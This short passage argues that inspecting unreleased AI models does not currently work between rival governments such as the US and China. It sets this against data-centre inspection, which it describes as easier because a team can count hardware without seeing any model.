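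METR measured how fast Anthropic was improving, but a rival government would also want to know how good the best model was. The Chinese government would have to rely for that information on an American organisation working with an American company's permission, and Anthropic's reason for hiding evidence from its competitors applies at least as strongly to China. Inspection would need changes to work for data centres, where a small team could count racks without seeing any model. Inspection of unreleased models does not currently work between rivals, because the evidence that would convince the other side could also help it catch up.
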